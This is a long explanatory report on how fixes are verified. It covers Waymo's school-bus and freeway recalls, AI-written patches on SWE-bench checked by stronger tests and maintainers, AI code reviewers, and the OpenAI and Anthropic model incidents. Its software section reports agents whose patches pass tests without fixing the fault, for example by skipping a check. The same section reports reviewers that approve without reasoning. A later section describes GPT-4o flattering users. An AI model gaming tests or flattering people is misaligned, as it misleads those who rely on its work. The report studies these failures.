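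The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, is investigating the Austin violations under the number HWY26FH007. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) presents the agency's preliminary findings and describes one incident from this period in detail.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

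### A fix for the cause and a hazard that remains

The cause given in the recall report does not seem to explain what happened on 12 January. The car stopped, then drove on after a person gave it a wrong answer. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it drove on because its software had determined that it was blocking the bus. Given the wrong answer, the car would have passed the bus even with a fully working hotfix.

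A fix can remove the recorded cause of a hazard without removing the hazard, if it has another cause. Here the hazard is a car driving past children who are getting on or off a bus. Waymo's report attributes this to one cause, the software wrongly determining that the car is in the way. But in its information request, NHTSA defined the problem by its outcome, which includes passing a school bus at any time while the stop arm is out. An engineer checking the hotfix could fairly exclude the 12 January incident, but anyone deciding whether the cars are now safe around school buses should count it.

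Signs of other causes appeared before January. Hafezizadeh said that some cars had not stopped before they approached the bus, whereas the recall report describes cars that were stopped or stopping and then drove on. A car that never slows down may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, in which case changing its priorities would not help.

The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered "No", which sent the stopped car on. The video may have been unclear, or the assistant may have seen other cars driving past and concluded that the bus was not loading. The prompt also combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and a "No" could answer either. Automation bias is an unlikely explanation, because the prompt was an open question and contained no verdict from the software for the assistant to accept.

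To determine which explanation is right, investigators need a review entry like the one in the refund log, the images the assistant saw, and a record of any delay in receiving them. Waymo could improve training, make the prompt clearer, or stop a single "No" from overriding what the car's own cameras detect. On 3 December, almost six weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street, the regulator asked about the criteria that allow a remote assistant to send a car past a stopped bus.

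A correction record can handle this by giving the hazard its own entry and listing the causes under it. In March 2026, such a record might have looked like this.

```
HAZARD H1  car passes a stopped school bus
           status:  open, latest known case 14 January 2026

CAUSE C1   car judges that it is blocking the bus
           fix:     hotfix, complete 17 November 2025
           status:  validated by Waymo, method not stated

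CAUSE C2   remote assistant wrongly answers "No"
           fix:     none recorded
           status:  NTSB investigating

CAUSE C3   unknown: cars that did not stop at all
           fix:     none recorded
           status:  needs diagnosis
```

If the whole case had only one status field, someone would have to mark it either "fixed", which is true of C1 at best, or "open", which would not show the work done on C1.

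Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses. Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passings a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000. Robotaxis account for a tiny share of these, but human drivers make up most of the city's traffic, so a fair comparison would need each group's violations per encounter with a school bus. That comparison still would not show whether the hotfix worked, because robotaxis could be better than people at stopping for buses even if it did nothing.

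### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate. NHTSA said it opened this one because "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The remedy date is 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had updated the last affected car. Investigators also want to know what caused the later incidents.

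Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing, points out that a query is not a finding that the remedy failed and that the total number of incidents is hidden. Without the total and the dates, "a majority" is hard to interpret. The first known event came eight weeks before the rollout ended, and the query came almost 51 weeks after the rollout ended. If there were 40 incidents, with 15 spread over the first period and 25 over the second, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.9 to 0.5.

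The later incidents show that the hazard remained after the fix. The query will have to determine whether the fix reduced it.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", Reuters reported. The query was still open on 20 November, when Reuters mentioned it in a story about two new recalls, which The Straits Times published as *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo's reply is an informal effectiveness check, and simple statistics can show how much evidence an event-free period provides.

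### How many days without an event are enough

The 12 citations in the recall report fall within 50 days, a rate of 12/50 = 0.24 a day. Suppose Waymo wants to show that the rate has dropped by at least 90%, to 0.024 a day or less. If events occur independently and at a constant rate *r*, the probability of seeing none in *T* days is e^(−*rT*). For 95% confidence, *T* must be long enough for this probability to be no more than 5% when *r* is 0.024:

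e^(−0.024*T*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln(20)/0.024 ≈ 3/0.024 = 125 days.

A fleet whose rate had fallen by exactly 90% would average about three events in 125 days. If the rate had fallen by less, the average would be higher, and the chance of seeing no events in that period would be less than one in 20. The same calculation gives the following periods for other targets.

| Fall in the rate to be shown | Days without an event |
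|---|---|
| 50% | 25 |
| 75% | 50 |
| 90% | 125 |
| 99% | about 1,250 |

The check can continue after a single event, but showing a 90% fall then takes 198 days instead of 125. The method also treats the original rate as exact, although it comes from only 12 events and is also subject to chance. A test that allows for chance in both periods requires about 142 event-free days.

The 125 days from 17 November 2025 would have ended on 22 March 2026. Austin reported violations well before then, so the fleet as a whole did not pass. Waymo could argue that the hotfix should be judged only on events with the recorded cause. That is a reasonable test of the hotfix if someone outside Waymo can check how the company assigns causes.

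All of these periods assume that the cars meet stopped school buses as often after the fix as before it. School holidays are the most obvious exception. They provide almost no evidence of how a car behaves near a school bus, so they should not count towards the period. With four weeks of holidays between November and spring, the 125 days would have run until 19 April.

A larger fleet reduces the number of event-free days needed to show that a fix worked. Waymo added 771 vehicles in Texas in six months of 2026, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). If the cars meet buses 50% more often than before, 83 event-free days provide as much evidence as 125 did. The best solution is to count encounters with buses instead of days. If cars wrongly passed one bus in 500 before the fix, showing that the rate fell by 90% takes about 15,000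 encounters without a violation, whatever the season or fleet size. Waymo's cars film their surroundings, so the company could probably produce the number of encounters, which NHTSA requested in December 2025.

The calculation also assumes that the share of violations detected stays constant, so that it cancels out. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so a car that illegally passes one is quite likely to get a citation. In a district without cameras, a police officer or another witness has to report the violation. If Waymo expands mainly into such districts, the share of violations that lead to citations will drop, and the number of citations may drop too, even if the cars have not improved. If the chance of detection halves, the event-free period has to double to 250 days.

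Waymo's claim does fairly well by this standard. There are 223 days between the end of March and 9 November 2026. On 17 August, Austin's new school year was still about to begin (Aldis, 2026, *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts*). Subtracting 11 weeks for the summer leaves 146 days, which is just enough even for the stricter test. If exposure and detection have stayed about the same, the lack of citations is decent evidence of a large improvement.

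The event-free period, however, is not good evidence that the November 2025 hotfix worked. It began about four months after the rollout ended, so its cause probably came later. Waymo's "significant improvements" might include new software, new instructions for remote assistants or different routes. The recall report, which is the public record of the correction, describes only the November release. Waymo would need to add entries for later fixes, with dates and causes, before anyone could tell which change had worked.

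### Suspending freeway driving before the fix

In December 2025, Waymo kept its cars driving near schools while it defended its fix. When its cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways the following spring, the company stopped the activity before repairing the software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, gives the chronology.

In April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs in six separate events. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. The next day, the company restricted freeway driving again until it had identified and dealt with the root causes. It reported the recall on 12 June, when the remedy was still in development, according to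 the regulator's acknowledgement. NHTSA (2026) lists the limits on operations as an interim measure.

Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The new software improved recognition of construction zones, gave these zones priority over other freeway hazards and slowed cars down when they might be in one. Remote assistants also got more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. This remedy covered several causes, whereas the school-bus report explained only one.

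The suspension protected road workers during the five weeks when the cause was uncertain. It also disrupted Waymo's service less than the Austin school district's request would have. A robotaxi can take city streets instead of the freeway, but it can't avoid school buses without leaving residential areas, and the district's proposed hours came to more than eight a day. This difference in disruption may explain Waymo's different choices better than any difference in the danger to people.

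Even so, Waymo recorded eight more incidents of its cars entering closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in all its markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall, 26E086, for 4,488 vehicles, with the remedy again in development.

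These incidents also show a weakness in the event-free calculation. The June recall report lists 13 events in the 37 days between 11 April and 18 May. At that rate, 85 days without an event would be needed to show a 90% fall in the rate. The period from 25 June, when freeway driving began to resume, to 1 October lasted 98 days. If no car entered a closed lane in that time, the June fix would have passed the check, yet 11 incidents then followed over 40 days.

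The calculation is wrong because the events were not independent. Five of the 13 happened on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area, where a single arrangement of cones could mislead one car after another. It is safer to count days with at least one event. There were three in the 37 days, which raises the required period from 85 days to about 370. School-bus violations probably cluster less, since a bus usually meets only a few Waymo cars at each stop, but several violations at the same awkward junction should still count for less than the same number spread across the city.

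Cars that are suspended from the freeway also provide no evidence about how they would behave there. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California will keep its ban until Waymo "demonstrates to the Department that it has taken effective corrective actions", and that the department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo is collecting some by continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can brake before a car reaches the workers. If the old software entered one in every 50 closed lanes, the specialists would have to drive past about 1,500 closures without an attempted entry to show a 90% fall in that rate. They would also have to log each attempt they prevented, because a test that counted only actual entries would mostly measure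 how alert the specialists were.

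## Software patches: what passing tests and human reviewers each show

Waymo reported that its school-bus update had passed validation, but outsiders could not tell how much that proved. Fixes to open-source software are easier to judge because the code, the faults and the tests are all public. Researchers have rechecked thousands of patches (changes to a program's code) that had passed their tests, using stronger tests, human reviewers or AI reviewers. AI agents wrote most of these patches, but banks and benefits offices have to check their own fixes with much the same tools.

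Most of the measurements use SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task comes from an issue, a report of a fault or missing feature that the project's developers have since dealt with. An agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to write a patch. An automated grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen:

1. Tests that failed on the old code must now pass, which shows that the patch changed the faulty behaviour.
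2. Tests that passed on the old code must still pass, which guards against regressions.

A test can show that a repair fixed something only if the old code fails it. The bank in the first example recorded that version 3.3 passed all 60 test payslips, but it should also have recorded how many of them version 3.2 got wrong.

### Wrong patches that pass their tests

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) compares two repairs for a task involving SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point with ordinary coordinates produced an error saying that imaginary coordinates were not permitted. The developers corrected the check, which had been treating every number as imaginary. An AI agent instead made SymPy skip the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error and passed the tests, but it also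 let SymPy accept imaginary coordinates.

Wang and colleagues looked for such patches in the output of three agents. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI published after hiring 93 developers to screen out unfair ones. The benchmark's grader runs only the test files that the project's developers changed in their own fix. The researchers ran each project's full set of tests on the patches that the grader had passed, and 7.8% of them failed.

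The researchers then had a language model write tests to distinguish each agent's patch from the developers' patch, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently. A difference is not always an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a higher figure in *SWE-ABS*. They had a language model write stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but about 20% failed the stronger ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

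One of the new tests exposed a fault in patches for Django, a framework for building websites. Django had to send a database password to another program as text. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches passed even though they did not convert a password stored as a number. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

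Yu and colleagues first aimed their tests at lines of code near the change that no test had run. This raised the number of tasks in which the new tests caught at least one bad patch only from 190 to 198. They then had the model write plausible but faulty versions of the developers' patch and wrote tests to catch those, which raised the number to 251. Vendors like to report coverage, the share of the code that their tests run, but a test can run a line without checking its result.

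The problem is older than language models. Yu and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues (2015) on programs that repaired code automatically, whose patches could pass the tests without fixing the fault. Human programmers also write faulty fixes, as Yin and colleagues documented in 2011.

The 20% figure is probably too high, because stronger tests can be too strict. Yu and colleagues checked their own tests by hand and found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests that required details of the developers' patch. They corrected these, but some overly strict tests seem to have remained. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) rechecked 60 Django patches that the stronger tests had rejected and judged eight correct. They also rechecked 30 patches that had passed and found three wrong.

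That left 55 wrong patches. For 32 of these, an AI model judged that the issue did not require the behaviour that the failing test checked. Nobody has confirmed those judgements, but they raise the question of what a patch should be judged against. If the issue never mentions numeric passwords, a patch that ignores them does what the issue says but not what the developers intended. A verification entry, like an error entry, therefore has to state which standard was applied.

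### Maintainers refuse about half of the passing patches

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of whether open-source maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project, would accept AI-written patches. It covers 296 patches for 95 issues, from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Four maintainers reviewed them. Two came from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. They worked on GitHub, where such projects normally do their reviews, and did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

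Maintainers can also disagree about good patches, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged into their main code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as the best achievable rate and scores models relative to it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%.

On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. If an agent passes the tests on half of its tasks, a gap of that size means maintainers would reject about half of its passing patches. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. It appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed patches for each of pytest and Sphinx, so some of that variation may reflect personal strictness.

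For a correction record, the maintainer's reason matters more than the verdict.

| Main reason for refusal | Did the fix fail? |
|---|---|
| The patch does not resolve the issue, or it has bugs | Yes |
| The patch breaks other code | It causes a regression, even if the original fault is gone |
| Poor code quality, such as long-winded code or disregard for the project's conventions | Not necessarily |

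The reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem. The next model, Claude 4 Opus, had only slightly more patches accepted, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors.

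Stronger tests found that a fifth or less of passing patches were wrong, compared with the half that maintainers refused. This suggests that most refusals had reasons other than a failure to fix the fault, although the agents and projects were different. Not all of the complaints were trivial, though. Even when METR counted every patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptance, the models' scores were only about half those from the grader.

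METR notes several limits to the study. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from 2025, and later models may do better. The maintainers lacked their usual automated checks. They may have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the baseline. METR found that the gap was widening by 9.6 points a year but considers this weak evidence because the result depends on the choice of models.

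### Tests that reject correct fixes

Tests can also reject a good patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. If a programmer solves the problem but gives the function another name, the tests stop with an error before checking any behaviour.

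In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, SymPy's developers fixed three issues with a single patch, but the benchmark's description covers only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose tasks that its model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. METR had its maintainers review 31 patches that the grader had failed, covering 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. Those patches were not a random sample either. A patch that fails its tests is usually invalid, but somebody should read the tests before rejecting it.

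The audit also found that the models' training data included some of the solutions. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had such a parameter, and the model then added it to the patch. The patch passed partly because the model reproduced a detail of the developers' repair from its training data. Similarly, an engineer who has the vendor's test cases before writing a fix can make them all pass without solving the general problem.

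OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

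The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Both groups looked only at tasks that the filter had flagged, so the true share may be higher. Lenient tests are also harder to notice in ordinary work, because programmers will complain when a correct patch fails, but few people investigate a patch that passes.

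### How often reviewers miss a defect

Human reviewers can catch bugs that tests miss, but they also miss many. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 bugs from open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the project merged the change and missed the other half, which developers fixed later. The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, counting only the five comments it ranked as most serious.

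The combined rate was 71.9%, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier, so figures go out of date quickly. Results were much worse on a large company's private code, where recognising more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. The benchmark cannot give a detection rate for human reviewers, because nobody knows how many bugs remain undiscovered.

Other studies found lower rates. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 known defects, and the best reviewer found about a third of them. The commercial product Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, even though AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful. Pereira and colleagues conclude that such agents should assist human reviewers and not decide alone what gets merged. The best agents they tested used older models than Claude Opus 5 and worked mainly from the text of the change, which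 probably explains much of the difference from Yang and colleagues' results.

Human and AI reviewers also tend to notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compares human reviewers with ChatGPT-4, now an old model, on 240 proposed changes. The model raised only 10% of the issues the humans raised, but about 40% of its additional comments pointed to meaningful problems.

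Shen and colleagues provide the most useful figures for a correction record because they evaluated reviewers only on patches that had already passed the tests. Three Claude models reviewed the same 90 Django patches, of which 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. The models could read the code and run their own tests, and an effort setting controlled how much work they did.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
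|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% |

Even the best reviewer let 45% of the wrong patches through. If many of the 32 disputed patches are acceptable, the reviewers did better than the table suggests. But without those patches, the sample is too small to show that more effort helps.

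At low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 approved 18 patches without writing any of its usual reasoning first, and six of those patches were wrong. Across all three models, every review without such reasoning ended in approval.

### What a test and a review are worth together

Bayes' rule, which calculates how evidence should change a probability, shows what each check adds. Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 fixes and 60% of them are right. Its tests pass 95% of the right fixes and 30% of the wrong ones. The probability that a fix is right, given that it passed, is

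(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30) = 0.57 / 0.69 ≈ 83%.

A reviewer now examines the fixes that passed. She accepts 90% of the right ones and 25% of the wrong ones.

| | Right fixes | Wrong fixes | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fixes | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Passed the tests | 570 | 120 | 83% |
| Then accepted by an independent reviewer | 513 | 30 | 94% |
| Then accepted by a reviewer who trusts the tests | 570 | 120 | 83% |

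The reviewer in the last row sees that the tests passed and approves everything. Each of those fixes now has two approvals in its record, but the reviewer's adds no evidence. A reviewer who properly examines half of the fixes and approves the rest without examining them would bring the share to 88%.

The tests and the independent reviewer between them also reject 87 of the 600 correct fixes. Of the 310 fixes that fail the tests, 30 are correct, so about one test failure in ten is a false alarm.

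The result also depends on how many fixes were right to begin with. If only 30% were right, perhaps because the engineers were guessing at the cause, then 58% of the fixes that passed the tests would be right, and 83% of those that also passed an independent review. When the cause entry is weak, a fix that passes any later check is therefore less likely to be right.

The 94% figure depends on the reviewer accepting 25% of wrong fixes whether or not they have passed the tests. This is probably optimistic, because wrong fixes that pass are often subtle, and a person may overlook the same unusual case that the test writer overlooked. If she accepts 60% of the wrong fixes that pass, 88% of the fixes she accepts are right.

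Shen and colleagues did a similar calculation with measured rates. By their count, the stronger tests reject 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the original tests, so about 83% are correct before any review. Of the patches Claude Opus 5.5 accepts, 87.5% are correct at low effort and 91.2% at high effort. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, only 67.5% of those accepted at high effort would be correct.

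### Keeping the reviewer independent

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed small programs with faults the researchers had planted. For some reviews, the developers started from a review written by ChatGPT. They kept 89% of its points and looked mostly at the parts of the code it mentioned. They found more minor problems than developers who worked without it, but no more serious ones, and they didn't save any time.

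Clinicians who review AI advice also tend to start from the machine's answer, and this habit is hard to see from outside. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code, some of it labelled as AI-written, although people had written all of it. The participants spent longer looking at the labelled code, up to 60% longer where it was complex, but their eye movements were no more thorough. The researchers did not measure how many faults people found, but the result is another reason not to assume that a long review was a careful one.

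Khojah and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a patch was automated. If a reviewer relies mainly on the test report, an organisation that counts both the report and the review is counting the same evidence twice. METR told its maintainers before they started that the patches had passed an automated grader. They still refused many of them, so they probably did not simply trust the tests.

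AI reviewers can depend on earlier evidence in other ways. Yang and colleagues describe agents that were misled by the description of a change or by a comment in the code. The best agent ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps and spent most of the rest reading and searching. Shen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 71% of the wrong patches when it seemed to rely on its memory of the developers' repair, and 46% otherwise, though harder patches could explain part of that difference. Using a different model to review may help, but two models trained on the same public code could well have memorized the same repair.

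As a safeguard, the engineers in the audit of SWE-bench Pro formed their own judgement from the task description, the tests and the developers' solution before they saw the automated analysis. Any organisation could do the same by hiding the test report until the reviewer has written down a verdict. The reviewer can still change the verdict afterwards, as long as the record keeps both versions. It also helps if the reviewer tries a few inputs that the author of the fix has not seen. Field data, such as the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars pass, are a third kind of evidence and can reveal situations that neither the tester nor the reviewer thought of.

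### What a verification entry should state

The entry "Tests passed, reviewer approved" could describe a fix in either of the last two rows of the table, where 94% or 83% of the fixes are right. A more informative entry for the bank's payslip software might look like this:

```
FIX          version 3.3, reads the pay period
STANDARD     monthly income within $1 of a loan officer's
             own calculation from the payslip

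TESTS        60 two-weekly payslips
             version 3.2: 60 wrong;  version 3.3: 60 right
             regression: full suite, 840 tests, all pass
             test author: engineer VE-2, who also wrote the fix

REVIEW       loan officer LO-7, 35 minutes
             saw before first verdict: the fix and the payslips,
             not the test report
             did: ran 3.3 on 15 payslips of her own choice
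             first verdict: accept;  final verdict: accept
             objections: function none; other code none;
             style: refusal letter is hard to read

NOT CHECKED  pay twice a month; pension letters
STATUS       verified for two-weekly pay; no data from use
```

The line for version 3.2 shows that the tests can detect the fault. The entry also gives the size of the regression suite, because a vendor that reruns only the tests nearest to the change could miss the kind of problem that Wang and colleagues found by running the full set. VE-2 wrote both the fix and the tests. This is common and not improper, but it makes the loan officer's 15 payslips more valuable than their number suggests.

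Separate fields for objections keep a complaint about style from counting as a failed fix, and keep a real fault from being hidden by a vague remark such as "needs work". If LO-7 had rejected version 3.3 only because of the letter, the bank could have released that version to stop the wrong refusals and improved the letter later.

The entry should also keep failed attempts. If VE-2 changed the software six times before all 60 payslips passed, the fix may work better on those payslips than it does for the bank's customers, and it would be sensible to test it next on new payslips. If VE-2 changed a test instead of the software, the entry should include the old test and the reason for the change. Sometimes the test was wrong, as in the `get_annotation` example, but loosening a test is also the easiest way to make a bad fix pass.

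## Language models: rollbacks, hidden bugs and tests of behavioural fixes

A programmer can usually say what a patch should do and write a test for it. That is harder when a chatbot flatters people, or when its answers have become slightly worse for some users some of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of such faults in their own products, but outsiders can check few of the figures.

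### OpenAI's flattering update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. By Sunday, the company could see that the new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

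Before release, the update had generally done well in offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared prompts, and in A/B tests, in which the company gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI weighed the users' approval against the testers' unease and released the update.

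A larger A/B test would not have exposed the fault, because the test measured thumbs up and down, preferences between two answers and patterns of use, and a flattering model could do well on all of these. More users would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the update. The testers' impressions, though vague, were the only evidence that pointed to the fault.

OpenAI's diagnosis concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and highly rated answers become more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much attention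 to short-term feedback and did not mention a combination of changes. Neither account describes an experiment that would test the diagnosis, such as retraining the model without the thumbs signal.

### What a rollback repairs

Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the harm quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a rollback, replacing the update with the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours, partly because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

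A rollback can stop a fault from doing harm before anyone knows its cause. It is also easier to verify than a new model, because the company already has data from the old version's use. But it discards the update's improvements and restores the old version's faults. OpenAI's staff had worried about sycophancy in GPT-4o before April, so the earlier version was not a reliable baseline. A rollback also leaves the training process unchanged, so the next update could have the same fault. OpenAI therefore announced changes to its release process as well.

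| Weakness in April | Change that OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| No release test measured sycophancy | Sycophancy tests become part of the release process |
| Good metrics outweighed the testers' doubts | Problems of behaviour, including personality, deception and reliability, can block a release even if A/B tests look good |
| Few users could comment before release | Volunteers try some updates in an "alpha" phase |
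| The A/B tests had no suitable signal for the fault | Better A/B tests and broader offline evaluations |
| OpenAI did not announce the update in advance and described it too briefly | Announcements even of subtle updates, with known limitations |

These commitments are sensible, but OpenAI set no measures of success for them. The rule about blocking releases would be the easiest to check later if the company recorded each release it delayed or stopped because of testers' doubts.

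Of the five links in a correction record, OpenAI's account documents the fix best, giving dates for the prompt change and the rollback. The error can also be judged against a published standard, because the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is provisional. The account includes almost no evidence that the fix worked, since OpenAI gives no measurement of sycophancy before the update, during it or after the rollback.

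Nothing links the fix to individual decisions. OpenAI can presumably tell which users received the update, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and many of those who got the update probably received only harmless flattery. Finding someone whom the model encouraged to do something rash would require searching the conversations. The company could more easily have told everyone who used the update that the model's advice had been too agreeable, but neither account mentions such a notice.

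### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. The company could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones and opened an investigation only in late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to faults in the software that runs the models, rather than to any change in the models themselves.

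| Fault | Began | Models | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Corrected routing from 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
| Misconfigured servers put stray characters into answers, such as Thai in English text | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rollback on 2 September |
| A shortcut for finding the likeliest next tokens sometimes lost the best one | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September, then an exact method |

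The routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally increased the share of misrouted requests to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in this period had at least one message misrouted.

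Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Average scores can also hide such a fault. Suppose a correctly routed model answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly and a misrouted one answers 60%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points. Anthropic would need to ask nearly a million questions before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. If 16% of requests were misrouted, about 2,600 questions each time would be enough.

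The comparison needs far fewer questions if engineers separate the results by type of server. About 80 questions sent to each type are then enough to detect a difference between 80% and 60%. An organisation that logs the model's name and version but not the server could not separate its past answers this way. Anthropic also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where a routing error can show up.

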